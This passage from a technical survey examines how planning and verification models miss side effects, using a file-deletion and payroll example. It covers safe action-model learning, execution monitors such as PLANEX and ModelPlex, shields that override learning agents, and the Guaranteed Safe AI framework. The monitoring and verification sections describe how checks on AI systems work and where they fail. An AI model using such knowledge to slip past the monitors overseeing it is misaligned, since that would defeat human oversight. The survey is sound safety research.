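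The definitions allow for such substitutes by treating an action whose preconditions are false as one that changes nothing, after which the plan continues. This is reasonable for a gripper that cannot lift a ball, but dangerous in the disk example. Suppose the author worries that the backup disk may be full and marks copied(f) as only a possible effect of copy(f). In the candidate where copying fails, delete(b) lacks its precondition copied(b), so the model predicts that the step does nothing and b survives. But the real command removes b without checking for a copy. The adapted measure would therefore count this case as safe even though the file is lost. The author can fix this by dropping copied(f) from the preconditions of delete(f) and relying on the invariant, or by having the action routine check for a copy before it deletes anything.

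Calculating robustness is hard even when the marks are right. Thirty marks give more than a billion candidate models, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. One of their methods adds hidden facts that record which marks are real, then searches for a plan that needs no observations during execution and succeeds with high enough probability. This method only works on small problems. Their planner PISA uses a randomised heuristic search instead and can handle much larger ones. An extension called CPISA also uses records of past successful plans.

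Marks can protect against an omitted effect before it does any harm, but only if somebody suspected it. The persistence rule still applies to all other omitted effects. In the NeurIPS version of the 2011 paper, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do state that an action neither affects nor depends on any fact missing from its lists. A modeler also can't mark an effect on the payroll program unless the model has a fluent for it.

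Language models could help by suggesting possible effects. The repair method in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* edits operators directly, and a wrong edit can delete a true effect. Wrongly marking an effect as possible usually does less damage, since it mainly makes the planner avoid some plans it could have used. A list of twenty possible effects of a delete command, most of them false, might still be useful if it included the loss of the copy. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and with enough false marks every plan looks bad.

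### Learning operators from recorded executions

The alternative is to learn what actions do from records of people or machines performing them. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) study how much can be learned this way when the system isn't allowed to experiment. Their example is a team of tiny robots that must deliver a drug inside a human body and probably can't make a new plan if the first one fails. The learner gets only recordings of successful plans, with the complete state before and after each action.

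Write a state as a set of literals, so that it contains either exists(f) or its negation for every file. For each recorded execution of an action a, let s be the state before and s′ the state after. Stern and Juba's method rests on two lines:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

A precondition must have been true every time the action ran, so the real preconditions are among the literals common to all the states it ran in. Any literal that became true during an execution must be an effect, and a literal that was false after some execution can't be one. The recordings usually leave some literals undecided, so the learner cautiously includes every possible precondition but only those effects that were observed to happen.

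*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to schemas, so a recording of one file's deletion counts as evidence about deleting any file. Suppose the synchronisation program is running and the learner knows nothing about delete(f) at first.

| Recordings | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | every literal about f | none |
| Someone deletes a file without a copy | exists(f), not copied(f) | not exists(f) |
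| Someone also deletes a file with a copy | exists(f) | not exists(f), not copied(f) |

With no recordings, the preconditions contradict each other, so the planner can never use the action. After one recording, the learned operator still doesn't include the destruction of copies, but using it is safe because it doesn't apply to a file that has a copy. The second recording adds that effect and removes the restriction at the same time.

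Stern and Juba prove that whenever the learned model permits an action in some state, the real action is possible there and produces exactly the predicted state. The action is possible by the first line above, since a state that contains every candidate precondition contains the real ones. Every learned effect is real, so the prediction could be wrong only if the learner missed a real effect. It can have missed a literal only if that literal was already true before every recorded execution. The literal is then one of the learned preconditions, so it is also true before the new execution, and making it true again changes nothing.

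This is the soundness that Lifschitz's theorem needs. The earlier remedies relied on the author's knowledge of the command to get it, whereas this one uses recordings. Juba and colleagues also prove that the model is no more cautious than it has to be, since every other safe model that agrees with the recordings also forbids any plan that this one forbids.

The learned operator can lose a safeguard that the author put in on purpose. The hand-written delete(f) requires a copy. If staff have only deleted files that had copies, copied(f) was true before every recorded deletion, and the learner keeps it as a precondition. If somebody then deletes an uncopied scratch file and the command works, the learner drops the precondition, correctly, because the command can run without a copy. The planner will then delete uncopied files unless someone states the invariant separately.

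### How many recordings it takes

The safety theorem holds for any number of recordings, including zero. What a larger number buys is a model that can solve problems. Stern and Juba assume that the recordings and the future problems come from the same probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can then solve all but a fraction ε of the solvable problems if the number of recorded plans is at least

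(2 ln d · |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. For the two-file disk, with four actions, four fluents and both error rates at 5%, the formula gives 1,256 recorded plans. With a hundred files it gives about 1.2 million.

Schemas remove the dependence on the number of files. The bound of Juba and colleagues is

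(1/ε) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

where N counts the ways of applying the model's predicates to the parameters of its operators. The file model has two predicates and two schemas with one parameter each, so N is 4 and 236 recorded plans are enough, however many files there are. For their own example, in which a truck delivers packages, N is 6 and the number is 324.

In the proof, a learned model is bad if its preconditions are so strict that they would rule out more than a fraction ε of new recordings. A particular bad model remains after m recordings with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, because any recording it rules out would have made the learner drop a precondition. Each literal pair can appear positively, negatively or not at all in each operator's preconditions and effects, so there are at most 3²ᴺ models. Multiplying this number by (1 − ε)ᵐ gives an upper bound on the probability that any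 bad model remains.

Such bounds cover the worst case. On twelve domains from planning competitions, the learner of Juba and colleagues recovered the real action model from at most two recordings. But those domains exactly fit the form the learner assumes, because people wrote them in the same language the learner uses for its models.

### What the recordings have to show

Juba and colleagues assume that actions have predictable effects, that the learner observes the whole state, and that it can tell which action ran on which objects. They also assume that preconditions and effects are plain lists of literals, with no conditional effects. They consider these assumptions reasonable in video games and other digital environments, and in warehouses fitted with reliable sensors.

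A full backup disk breaks the first assumption, at least if only the four fluents are considered. If every recording comes from a time when there was room, the learned model will say that copy(f) always works. A later recording in which copying fails would contradict the two lines above, which would together require copied(f) to be an effect and rule it out. That contradiction is a useful warning, but the published algorithm doesn't check for it, because it starts from an empty list of effects and only adds to it. A program could check both limits with little computation.

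The briefcase problem breaks the last assumption, because moving the briefcase has a conditional effect on the paycheck, which isn't one of the objects that the action names. Suppose every recording shows an empty briefcase. Stern and Juba's original learner treats each fact in the state as a possible precondition, so it permits the move only while the paycheck is outside, and is safe by accident. The version for schemas considers only facts about the briefcase and the two places. That restriction cut 1.2 million recordings to 236, but it also makes the learner permit the move when the paycheck is inside and wrongly predict that the paycheck stays at home.

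Later work tries to relax these limits. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the safe approach to effects that occur only under some condition. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) also covers effects on every object of some kind, as in the clause about the contents of a briefcase. It relies on exploration, so the learner has to run actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned. This does little harm in a simulator but could destroy a file on a company's disk.

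Recordings of the four fluents alone can't show that the payroll program stops. But a learner has one advantage over a human author, because it takes its vocabulary from the recordings. If a company also logged which of 300 programs were running, Stern and Juba's original learner would have 304 variables instead of 4, and would list the end of the payroll program among the effects of delete(a). The bound would rise from 1,256 recorded plans to about 34,500. The learner would also wrongly attribute to delete(a) the end of any program that happened to stop at the same time for another reason.

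These methods can find omitted effects, but they find an effect outside the author's vocabulary only if the recordings describe more of the world than the author's model does. While it is still learning, a cautious learner does no unpredicted damage to anything it observes. But to learn that deletion destroys copies, it needs a recording in which that happened, so somebody must already have lost a copy.

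### Models that merely fit the recordings

Many learning methods require only that the model agree with the examples. *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) turns the learning problem into a planning problem. The plan's first steps write the operators by removing preconditions and adding effects, and its later steps check that the operators turn each example's initial state into its final state. The method needs no intermediate states and can work without the list of actions. It also accepts partly written operators, so an author could use it to complete an unfinished domain within the given predicates.

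With so little information, several models may fit. Suppose file b starts without a copy, someone copies it and then deletes it, and at the end there is neither a file nor a copy. This could be because deletion destroys copies, or because copying never worked and deletion leaves copies alone. A search that stops at the first model that fits may return either. Under the second model, a planner would treat deleting file a as safe because a has a copy, but if the first model is true, both a and its copy would be lost. In this case, one could safely find out which model is right by copying a file and checking the backup disk before deleting anything.

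*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests a learner called NeSyAM when part of the scene is hidden, including a condition that hides exactly the regions the action changes, and reports that the learner handles this well. The test gives each predicate the role that the learner rates most probable and compares it with the true role. That is sensible for prediction, but for safety it drops the feature that made Stern and Juba's theorem possible, which was to assume the least convenient precondition whenever the evidence left doubt.

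*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) computes the whole range of models that agree with the demonstrations and keeps the two extremes, a safe model and a complete one. Plans from the safe model always work. The complete model may produce plans that fail, but whenever the true model allows a plan for a goal, the complete model allows one too. The method can also learn from failed demonstrations, which earlier safe learners ignore. Given enough demonstrations, both models converge on the true model.

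With both models, a system could respond to a request to clear the disk in one of three ways. If the safe model has a plan, the system can carry it out. If even the complete model has none, the request is impossible and the system can say so. If only the complete model has a plan, the recordings aren't enough to tell whether that plan is safe, so it would be good to ask a person.

### Inferring a missing predicate from a detour

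Fitting operators to recordings never adds a new predicate to the model. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020), in *Domain Concretization from Examples*, try to infer a missing predicate from the way people behave. In their first example, a robot has to bring a 3D-printed part to a worker. The part is hot when it leaves the printer, but the robot's model has no predicate for temperature. The robot watches a human teacher apply a coolant and then deliver the part. According to the robot's model, delivery alone would have been enough. If the teacher never wastes effort, the extra step must serve some purpose that the model can't express.

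In the second example, the robot is learning to pack, and its model allows items to be stacked in a box. The teacher puts item 1 in a box and item 2 on top of it, then opens a second box for item 3. This takes eight actions, while stacking item 3 on item 2 would have taken seven. The teacher uses the longer plan because item 2 is fragile, but the robot lacks the predicate not_fragile.

The method searches for the smallest change to the model that makes the teacher's behaviour optimal. It adds a new predicate with no assigned meaning, tries it in the preconditions and effects of different operators, and keeps each version in which the teacher's plan works and no better plan exists. Several versions usually fit a single demonstration. For example, stacking might require the lower item to have a property that item 2 lacks, or the upper item to have one that item 3 lacks. The robot therefore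 weighs these versions and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them, much as Nguyen and colleagues do with an author's marks. It must also guess which items have the new property, so with two items it gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 0.25.

Sharma and colleagues tested the search by deleting up to three predicates from two standard domains. An exhaustive search of possible changes ran out of time in almost every case with several missing predicates, while a search guided by the inconsistencies examined far fewer models. They supplied enough demonstrations for the final plan to succeed in every test case, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot behaves with too few.

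Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to finding an effect outside the vocabulary, but it depends heavily on the teacher. A teacher who opens a second box out of habit will make the robot invent a property that doesn't exist. The robot also assumes that it knows every possible action and that the missing feature isn't part of the goal. The second assumption matters for side effects because, in both examples, the true model represents the harm as an obstacle. For example, stacking requires that the lower item isn't fragile. If breakage were instead just another effect, and the goal were only to pack the items, a teacher who minimised effort would stack them and break one.

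An administrator who knows about the payroll program would presumably take precautions anyway, for instance by moving the employee list elsewhere before deleting file a. The robot could then invent a predicate that the move makes true and that deletion requires. The robot's model would not connect this predicate to wages, but its plans would keep the payroll program running.

Until a demonstration differs from the robot's own plan, the robot acts as if the missing feature didn't exist. Suppose the teacher has only delivered parts that had already cooled. Each demonstration matches the robot's plan, so the robot has no reason to look for a missing feature, and it will hand the worker a hot part the first time it encounters one. The robot in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* tests its guesses by acting, so it doesn't have to wait for a teacher,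 but the tests themselves can do the damage.

### Asking people what is dangerous

People can also say directly which situations worry them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, use this information in a planner that has a full model with probabilities but deliberately ignores unlikely outcomes to save time. If an ignored outcome occurs, the robot has to stop and make a new plan, which is dangerous in some places. For example, a robot on a pavement might slide into the street with probability 0.1 when driving fast and 0.02 when driving slowly. If the planner ignores sliding and the robot slides, it will have to stop in the street to replan.

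A person describes the features of states in which the robot shouldn't stop to plan. The planner then estimates from thirty small sample problems how likely the robot is to reach such a state. It uses all the outcomes in the full model where that probability is at least 0.25, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran 100 trials on each of three problems, one of which used electric car charging data from a university campus. In that problem, the states to avoid were those in which a car could no longer reach the charge its owner wanted before leaving. They report significantly fewer such side effects, with no effect on the running time.

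The person's answers restore omitted effects before any accident, but only effects that the full model already contained. The 0.25 threshold also leaves out some risks. A single fast move has a 10% chance of a slide, which is below the threshold, but three in a row have a 27% chance.

Complaints about results can reveal more, because people notice harms that the model has no fluent for. Suppose staff complain that they weren't paid after the system deleted file a, and the company adds a penalty of 100 to delete(a). The planner now avoids that action whenever a plan without it costs less than the penalty, although its model still contains nothing about wages.

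But the penalty can only distinguish between situations that the model's fluents distinguish. On a computer where the payroll program reads from a database instead, the four fluents have the same values, so the planner avoids the same deletion unnecessarily. The company might try to correct this by averaging the penalty over all its computers. If one in ten has a payroll program that depends on file a, the average penalty is 10. If the safe alternative has an action cost 12 higher than deletion, the planner will then delete a everywhere, including on the computers where this leaves staff unpaid. To treat the computers differently, the company needs a fluent that tells them apart. Complaints give it a reason to look for one, but the first complaint comes only after a missed payday, unless somebody who knows about the payroll program reads the plan beforehand.

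## Can monitoring during execution catch what the model missed?

An execution monitor compares what happened with what was expected, as staff do when they complain about a missed payday, but it can do so much sooner. Before each action, the domain model predicts which fluents will be true afterwards. The monitor checks the observed result against this prediction, then continues the plan, repairs it or stops. The idea is as old as STRIPS. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot must monitor its plans if its software cannot fully model its surroundings.

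A monitor can detect an omitted effect that nobody suspected beforehand. But the effect must change something the monitor observes, and the monitor must observe the change while there is still time to act.

### Checking whether the rest of the plan still works

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes Shakey's monitor, a program called PLANEX. For each point in the plan, PLANEX has a kernel, which is a list of the facts that the remaining steps rely on. It does not compare whole states. The last kernel contains the facts that prove the goal. The kernel before any action contains the action's preconditions, plus everything in the next kernel that the action does not supply. If a kernel is true and the remaining actions have the effects their operators list, the rest of the plan will reach the goal.

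Fikes and colleagues later stored the kernels in what they called a triangle table. For the plan copy(b), delete(a), delete(b) on the two-file disk, the essential entries are:

| Needed for | True from the start | Supplied by copy(b) | Supplied by delete(a) | Supplied by delete(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy(b) | exists(b) | | | |
| delete(a) | exists(a), copied(a) | none | | |
| delete(b) | exists(b) | copied(b) | none | |
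| the goal | none | none | not exists(a) | not exists(b) |

An action's kernel consists of the entries in its row and all the rows below it that lie to the left of the action's own column. The kernel for delete(b) is therefore exists(b), copied(b) and not exists(a).

Before every step, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and runs the action for the first true kernel. It can therefore skip a step whose purpose is already achieved or repeat one that failed. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to find a plan that makes one true.

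Fikes describes how this should work when the robot has to push three boxes together, but its model has box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unknown box, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to its model. PLANEX repeats the step. The robot reaches the place where box 1 should be, finds nothing, takes another picture and corrects the box's location. Box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the push that would have brought them together. When the robot finds the door closed, STRIPS plans a route through two other doors, and PLANEX then returns to the last step of the original plan.

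This strategy would also have removed the pointless climb from the 1971 plan for turning on a light. Once the robot is next to the box, the kernel for pushing it is true, so PLANEX would never make the robot climb on and off first.

### Side effects that do not obstruct the plan

The kernel for delete(b) does not contain copied(a), because neither delete(b) nor the goal depends on it. Suppose a monitor like PLANEX reads all four fluents from the real disk before each step. The table shows what happens in the four circumstances where the unmonitored plan lost files.

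| Circumstances | Kernels based on the goal alone | Kernels that also include the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| The copy folder mirrors deletions | a and b are lost, and the monitor reports success | a is lost, but the system stops before deleting b |
| The backup disk is full | the system keeps repeating copy(b), and no file is lost | the same |
| Another user removes the copy of b after step 2 | the system copies b again, and no file is lost | the same |
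| The record that a has a copy is false | the system copies a first, and no file is lost | the same |

The monitor in the middle column prevents every loss except the one caused by an omitted effect. In the mirrored folder case, the kernel for `delete(b)` is still true after `a` and its copy are gone, so the system continues.

Fikes and colleagues wanted the table to show each operator's important effects "as opposed to side effects". This made sense because the robot's theorem prover took a long time to check each fact. They also considered replanning after every step but rejected it because it required too much computation. Replanning takes much less computation now, but it would not have saved b, because a planner that started afresh after delete(a), with only the original goal, would choose delete(b) again.

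Adding the invariant to the goal puts copied(a) into the kernel for delete(b). After the first deletion, the monitor finds that copied(a) is false. No other kernel is true, and no operator can restore the file or its copy, so the system stops before deleting b, but a is already lost. A monitor that compared all four fluents with their predicted values would detect the loss even if nobody had stated the invariant. It would also raise an alarm over harmless differences, such as an extra copy that someone else had made.

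The table assumes that the monitor reads the disk. PLANEX proved its kernels from the robot's stored model, which the action routines corrected when the robot bumped into something or took a picture. If the copy command on a full disk finishes without an error message and no routine checks that the copy exists, copied(b) stays true in the model and the monitor approves deleting b.

### Looking for an explanation

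Repeating copy(b) on a full disk does no harm but achieves nothing. To do better, a system has to work out why the action failed. Martin and Thielscher built a system, described in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, that plans on the default assumption that nothing abnormal will interfere. When an action turns out to be impossible or does not produce its intended effects, the system looks for an assumption to give up.

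In their example, a robot cannot move block A onto block B. The block may be immovable or the robot's gripper may be broken. The system drops one default at a time and keeps the explanations that account for the failure and for everything it observed earlier. The author ranks the possible abnormalities, and the system tries the likeliest first. A broken gripper ranks above an immovable block, but an immovable block ranks above two broken grippers. If two robots fail to move the same block, the system therefore infers that the block is immovable. The system then adds the explanation to its description of the current state and makes a new plan.

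Martin and Thielscher tested the system on a LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices marked on a cardboard floor plan. In one run, the robot missed a marker, but nothing appeared to be wrong until much later. The system then inferred the earlier miss, worked out where the robot really was, and planned the rest of the delivery from there. A monitor that considered only the latest action could not have traced the problem back to the missed marker.

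The system takes its explanations from a list that the modeler wrote. For the LEGO robot, the list contained two kinds of abnormality. If the list for the file model included a broken network connection but not a full disk, the system would attribute a failure caused by a full disk to the network. The system also searches for an explanation only when an intended effect is missing. On the disk with the mirrored folder, delete(a) does remove a, so the search never starts.

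### Carrying a proof over to one run

None of these monitors comes with a theorem about what passing the checks proves. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) provides one for systems such as cars, trains and robots, in which a program controls a physical process. It takes a model already proved safe and derives from it a formula that a computer can check while the real system runs.

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the flow into the tank (negative when water drains) and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The controller may choose any flow with

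−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

so that even the largest permitted inflow cannot overfill the tank before the next decision. The monitor compares each observation with the previous one. If x⁺ is the new level, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time that has passed, it checks that f⁺ was within these limits, that t⁺ is at most ε, that neither level is negative, and that

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99.2, and the controller sets the inflow at least every 2 seconds. The largest permitted inflow is 0.4 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.3, the level after 2 seconds should be 99.8. A reading of 99.5 fails the check, although the tank is far from empty and has not overflowed. The water is not behaving as the model predicts, perhaps because of a leak, so the safety proof no longer applies. Checking only for an overflow would be useless, as Mitsch and Platzer point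 out, because it would detect the problem only after the water had spilled.

Their central theorem makes four assumptions:

- Somebody has proved that every run of the model from a permitted initial state is safe.
- The real system starts in a permitted state.
- Every pair of consecutive observations passes the monitor.
- Quantities that the model treats as constant do not change, except those that neither the model, the monitor nor the safety condition mentions.

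The theorem's conclusion is that the system is safe at every observation. To prove it, Mitsch and Platzer show that a pair of observations can pass only if the model has a run from one to the other. These runs join into a single run of the model, and every run of the model is safe.

The same argument works for plans. If F(w) is again the set of fluents that are true in the real state w, the check after operator o takes the system from w to w⁺ is:

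F(w⁺) = (F(w) \ del(o)) ∪ add(o)

If the initial description is true and every step passes the monitor's check, each computed description is true of the disk at the time of the check, and so is the invariant. Lifschitz's theorem reaches the same conclusion by assuming that every operator is sound, which is a claim about every state that meets the operator's preconditions. The monitor has to check only the state that occurred, but it can do so only after the action has run.

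Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors that work before a command takes effect. One checks whether the verified model permits the controller's choice, and if it doesn't, a safe default replaces that choice. The other checks whether the choice would remain safe if the physical process deviated from the model by up to a given amount before the next decision. Somebody has to supply that amount, because without a limit on how far reality can depart from the model, Mitsch and Platzer say, "safety guarantees are impossible". On the two-file disk, the corresponding limit might include the possibility that deleting a file also removes its copy. The monitor would then block delete(a), but only because somebody had thought of that possibility when setting the limit.

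Their method also lets the engineer decide how much to monitor. The engineer can add variables that the model leaves unchanged, and the monitor will check that they stay the same, so the system tests the persistence rule instead of assuming it. The engineer can also leave out irrelevant quantities, such as the temperature of the water, which may then vary without affecting the theorem. The file model likewise leaves out the payroll program, so changes to that program don't affect the theorem either.

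### Successors to ModelPlex

Later work connects these monitors to real code and to learned controllers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, which generates verified executable programs from verified models, and tried the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. This addresses the kind of gap between proof and running code where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. The model of the physical environment may still be inaccurate, and the monitors check for that during the run.

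A monitor needs only the values before and after a decision, so it can also supervise a controller that nobody understands. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies ModelPlex to neural networks that drive cars. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses such a monitor to override a learning agent, for example when a train would accelerate too close to the point where it must stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still gives monitors this role. They observe the deployed system, and the safety constraints determine when a verified safe controller should take over.

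### When observation contradicts the model

A system that switches to a safe default each time its model fails may be unable to do its job. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) start with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The system takes only actions that are safe according to all the remaining models. When an observation contradicts a model, the system discards that model, which gives it more actions to choose from.

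The theorem guarantees safety if one of the initial models is accurate and the system always has at least one action that is safe according to every model not yet contradicted by an observation. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every action the system takes is safe according to it.

The system can rule out wrong models faster by choosing safe actions on whose results the models disagree. If every state has such an action for each wrong model, the system will, with probability 1, eventually eliminate all but the accurate one. In a simulation of cruise control, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. The system had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method that used a single model. Fulton and Platzer included the true model in the initial set for these experiments, so the results do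 not show what happens when it is missing.

On the two-file disk, the set might contain one model in which the copy folder mirrors deletions and another in which it doesn't. Under the first, deleting either file loses it even if it has been copied, so the system is only allowed to make copies. Copying has the same result in both models, so the system learns nothing from it and can never delete anything.

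### What a monitor observes, and how soon

In the payroll example, the four fluents have the same values whether or not the program reads file a, so a monitor that reads only those fluents gives the same result in both cases, whatever models over them are chosen. If it stops the plan on a computer where the program needs file a, it also stops the plan on one where nothing is wrong.

The monitor can observe more than the planner's model describes. It could record which programs are running before and after each action, and stop the plan if one has ended. This would detect the payroll failure even though the planner has no fluent for it. But the model makes no prediction about running programs, so somebody has to decide which changes should stop a plan. On a computer with hundreds of programs, some will end for ordinary reasons during any long plan.

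Detection must also come early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose the harm becomes permanent at time T after the action, the monitor takes time d to detect it, and the response takes time r. Monitoring prevents permanent harm only if d + r < T.

With the mirrored folder, a and its copy disappear together, so T is almost zero and no check after delete(a) can save a. For the payroll program, T may be several weeks. If the monitor reports at once that the program has stopped, someone can restore a from its copy and restart the program before payday.

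A delayed effect makes d longer. If the synchronisation program runs only at night, every check passes during the day, and by the next morning neither file has a copy. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) considers a similar difficulty in physical systems, where a monitor that relies on sensor measurements detects some departures from the model only through their physical effects. The system could have recovered if the fallback had taken over when the departure began.

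### Trial runs and reversible actions

A trial run can reveal a side effect before it does any harm. An administrator could create a scratch file, copy it, delete the original and check whether the copy is still there. This test is informative because the models predict different results, and safe because nobody needs the scratch file. The two-file disk had no action that was both. If the synchronisation program runs at night, the administrator has to wait until morning before trusting the result.

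A trial on the scratch file would not reveal the payroll failure, because the payroll program does not read that file. Running the whole plan on a duplicate of the computer would reveal it, if the duplicate also runs the payroll program and someone checks it afterwards. A trial can also miss a fault that occurs only under real conditions, as may have happened when NASA tested its Remote Agent on Earth.

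The other response is to make T longer by choosing actions that the system can undo. The system could move a to a holding folder instead of deleting it, and empty that folder a week later. If the synchronisation program treats the move as a deletion, it removes the copy, but a is still in the holding folder. The monitor finds that copied(a) is false, and the system moves a back. This time both files survive, although the author still knew nothing about the mirroring. The holding folder also protects the payroll if someone notices within the week that the program has stopped.

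The drawback is that the files take up space for another week. Emptying the folder is still irreversible, so the wait has to be longer than the slowest check that matters. A plan should also delay its irreversible steps until the results of the other steps are known. On this disk, that means moving both files before deleting either.

The model can be wrong about whether an action is reversible, because that depends on the action's effects. Fikes and colleagues mention plans in which one operator exactly cancels another, so PLANEX treats the states before and after the pair as the same, and their fluents do match. If payday falls while file a is in the holding folder, moving the file back restores all four fluents, but the staff have still not been paid.

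## What do proposals for provably safe AI assume about the world?

In the payroll example, a gap between the model and the world leaves one company's staff unpaid. Some researchers want to use proofs of the same general kind to keep much more powerful systems from doing much greater harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of such proposals. Two of its 17 authors, Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, had already co-written papers on how the models used in planning and verification fail to describe the world fully.

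Proponents of provably safe AI argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance about dangerous systems, because testers can miss a failure and conditions in use drift away from test conditions. They compare the problem to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better civil engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

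### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

In the formal definition, a policy π chooses the AI's actions. The world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ maps each pair of a policy and a world model to a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted range.

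The planner for the two-file disk fits this scheme. Its domain model is m, the plan is π, the invariant is ψ, and the plan checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a planner can serve as a self-verifying AI system, but they mention the limitation that classical planners use deterministic models whose variables are all true or false. Removing that limitation would let the file model represent an unreliable copy command, but the model would still omit the payroll program.

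They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody built it successfully. The table shows some of the grades.

| Part | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
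| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof people can read and check |

For a strong guarantee, they want a verifier of grade 8 or above. At grade 8, someone can stop the verifier after a finite time and know how much it has not covered.

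The highest grade for a world model limits what a specification can cover. A specification that holds in every possible world can only concern the system's outputs, because the consequences of those outputs differ from world to world. For example, a proof that a planner never issues a certain command establishes the plan claim, that no plan contains the forbidden act, but it does not establish what the permitted commands do.

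Under the definition, the world model should include "all potential future effects" that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them where feasible. Weld and Etzioni similarly required action descriptions to list every change. In both cases, the proof assumes this condition without establishing it. Which effects count as relevant also depends on the specification. If the specification requires only that no file be lost, a model with four fluents about files can satisfy the condition even on a computer where deleting file a stops the payroll program.

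### Building the model and expressing doubt about it

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be impossible for an AI that deals directly with people, the economy or an ecosystem, so they look for ways to automate the work. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program that people could read. Alternatively, a learning system could infer a probability distribution over many theories from data, which would make it less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation.

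Their most ambitious option is to prove that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. This resembles the condition for an over-approximation, with the laws of physics in place of the action routine. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of human cells, which somebody has to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models among its research priorities and describes them as still challenging to construct.

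Higher grades require stricter checks. At grade 2, people test whether the learned distribution gives enough weight to models that humans have already proposed, for example in scientific papers. At grade 3, experts audit the models in full. Both checks can expose a missing effect only if the people checking know about it, as is also true when Lin compares derived effects with one's expectations.

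A world model can also include Bayesian uncertainty, where each possibility has a probability, or Knightian uncertainty, where the possibilities are only listed and the verifier has to allow for every one. A model can combine the two because the definition uses sets of probability distributions. Suppose whoever wrote the file model suspects that a synchronisation program mirrors deletions. If it does, the plan copy(b), delete(a), delete(b) loses both files.

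| How the model treats mirroring | Guaranteed probability that no file is lost |
|---|---|
| It leaves mirroring out | 1 |
| Mirroring has probability 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mirroring has a probability somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mirroring may or may not occur, with no probability given | 0 |

The third row is useful because, unlike the marks of Nguyen and colleagues, it does not require the author to invent an exact number. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the last row's approach for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A verifier could instead check the specification against every behaviour in a broad set.

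Every row below the first depends on someone having thought of mirroring, and none can represent uncertainty about something missing from the model, such as the payroll program.

### A moonrise over Greenland

The objection that a proof applies only to its model is much older than these proposals. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers assessing the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

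Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented this false alarm, because there is no reason to expect that the formal specification would have included the moon either. The system could represent missiles but not the moon, so it classified the moon's echo as missiles. In planning terms, something outside the vocabulary made the initial description false.

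He argues that a correctness proof shows that a program agrees with a specification, and that people write both in terms of the same model. He would call the result "relative consistency". The proof does not address whether the model matches the world. Models have to leave things out to be usable, but an action takes place in the whole world, including the parts the modeller left out.

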